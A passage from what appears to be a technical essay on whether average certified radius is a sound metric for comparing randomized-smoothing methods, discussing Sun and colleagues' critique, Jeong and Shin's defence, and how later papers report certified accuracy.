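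Sun and colleagues built the method in the bottom row to exploit ACR, yet it has the highest score at every positive radius under the measure they recommend, which complicates their critique. A high ACR was therefore a reasonable guide to certified accuracy at larger radii, but a poor guide to accuracy on unaltered images, which the full curve shows at radius 0. Sun and colleagues also say that the field has made progress and that existing methods raise certified accuracy at large radii.

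### The case for ACR, and practice since the critique

Jeong and Shin's use of ACR avoids much of the criticism. They reported certified accuracy at many radii and added ACR as a single number for comparing networks that trade accuracy for robustness. If two certified accuracy curves cross, any ranking has to weight the radii somehow, and ACR weights every unit of distance equally. Jeong and Shin define robustness as the average distance from an input to the nearest misclassified one, and ACR is a lower bound on that average, apart from sampling failures.

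With σ and n fixed, ACR can also reveal a constant classifier, as it did when too much consistency regularisation made a network collapse on MNIST. These arguments support ACR as a supplement to the curve, but they don't justify calling a method the best on the basis of a 0.01 lead in ACR.

The critique seems to have drawn no published rebuttal, and researchers have only partly changed their practice. Three of its four authors later wrote *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which compares methods by certified accuracy at each radius. For σ = 1.00, its experiment with specialised networks uses the network they had built to raise ACR, which they judged the stronger specialist because of its performance at large radii.

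*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) also compares certified accuracies, at preset pairs of radius and noise level. But separate scores for each radius don't guarantee a fair comparison. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0, the paper reports 8.52% for σ = 0.25 and 12.5% for σ = 0.50. With 100,000 votes, CERTIFY can't return a radius above 0.95 for σ = 0.25 or 1.91 for σ = 0.50, so these scores can't come from the standard procedure on the usual pixel scale.

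*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which certifies predictions of an angle, also uses the average certified radius (ACR), but under another name. For each method, it selects the noise level that maximises the area under the certified accuracy curve, which equals the ACR. It then compares the methods by their whole curves and by the share of certified predictions that are correct.

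*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still treats ACR as an important quantity alongside certified accuracy. To study the effect of small samples, it also averages certified accuracy over evenly spaced vote-share thresholds between 50% and 100%. This average could serve as a less lopsided summary, though the paper doesn't propose it as one. Each correctly classified image counts in proportion to how far its vote share exceeds one half, so raising a share from 99% to 99.9% adds much less than raising it from 50% to 60%. In the two-class example, the constant classifier would score 0.5 and the one with 90% of the votes on every image would score 0.8. The average doesn't account for σ, so it can only compare networks at the same noise level.
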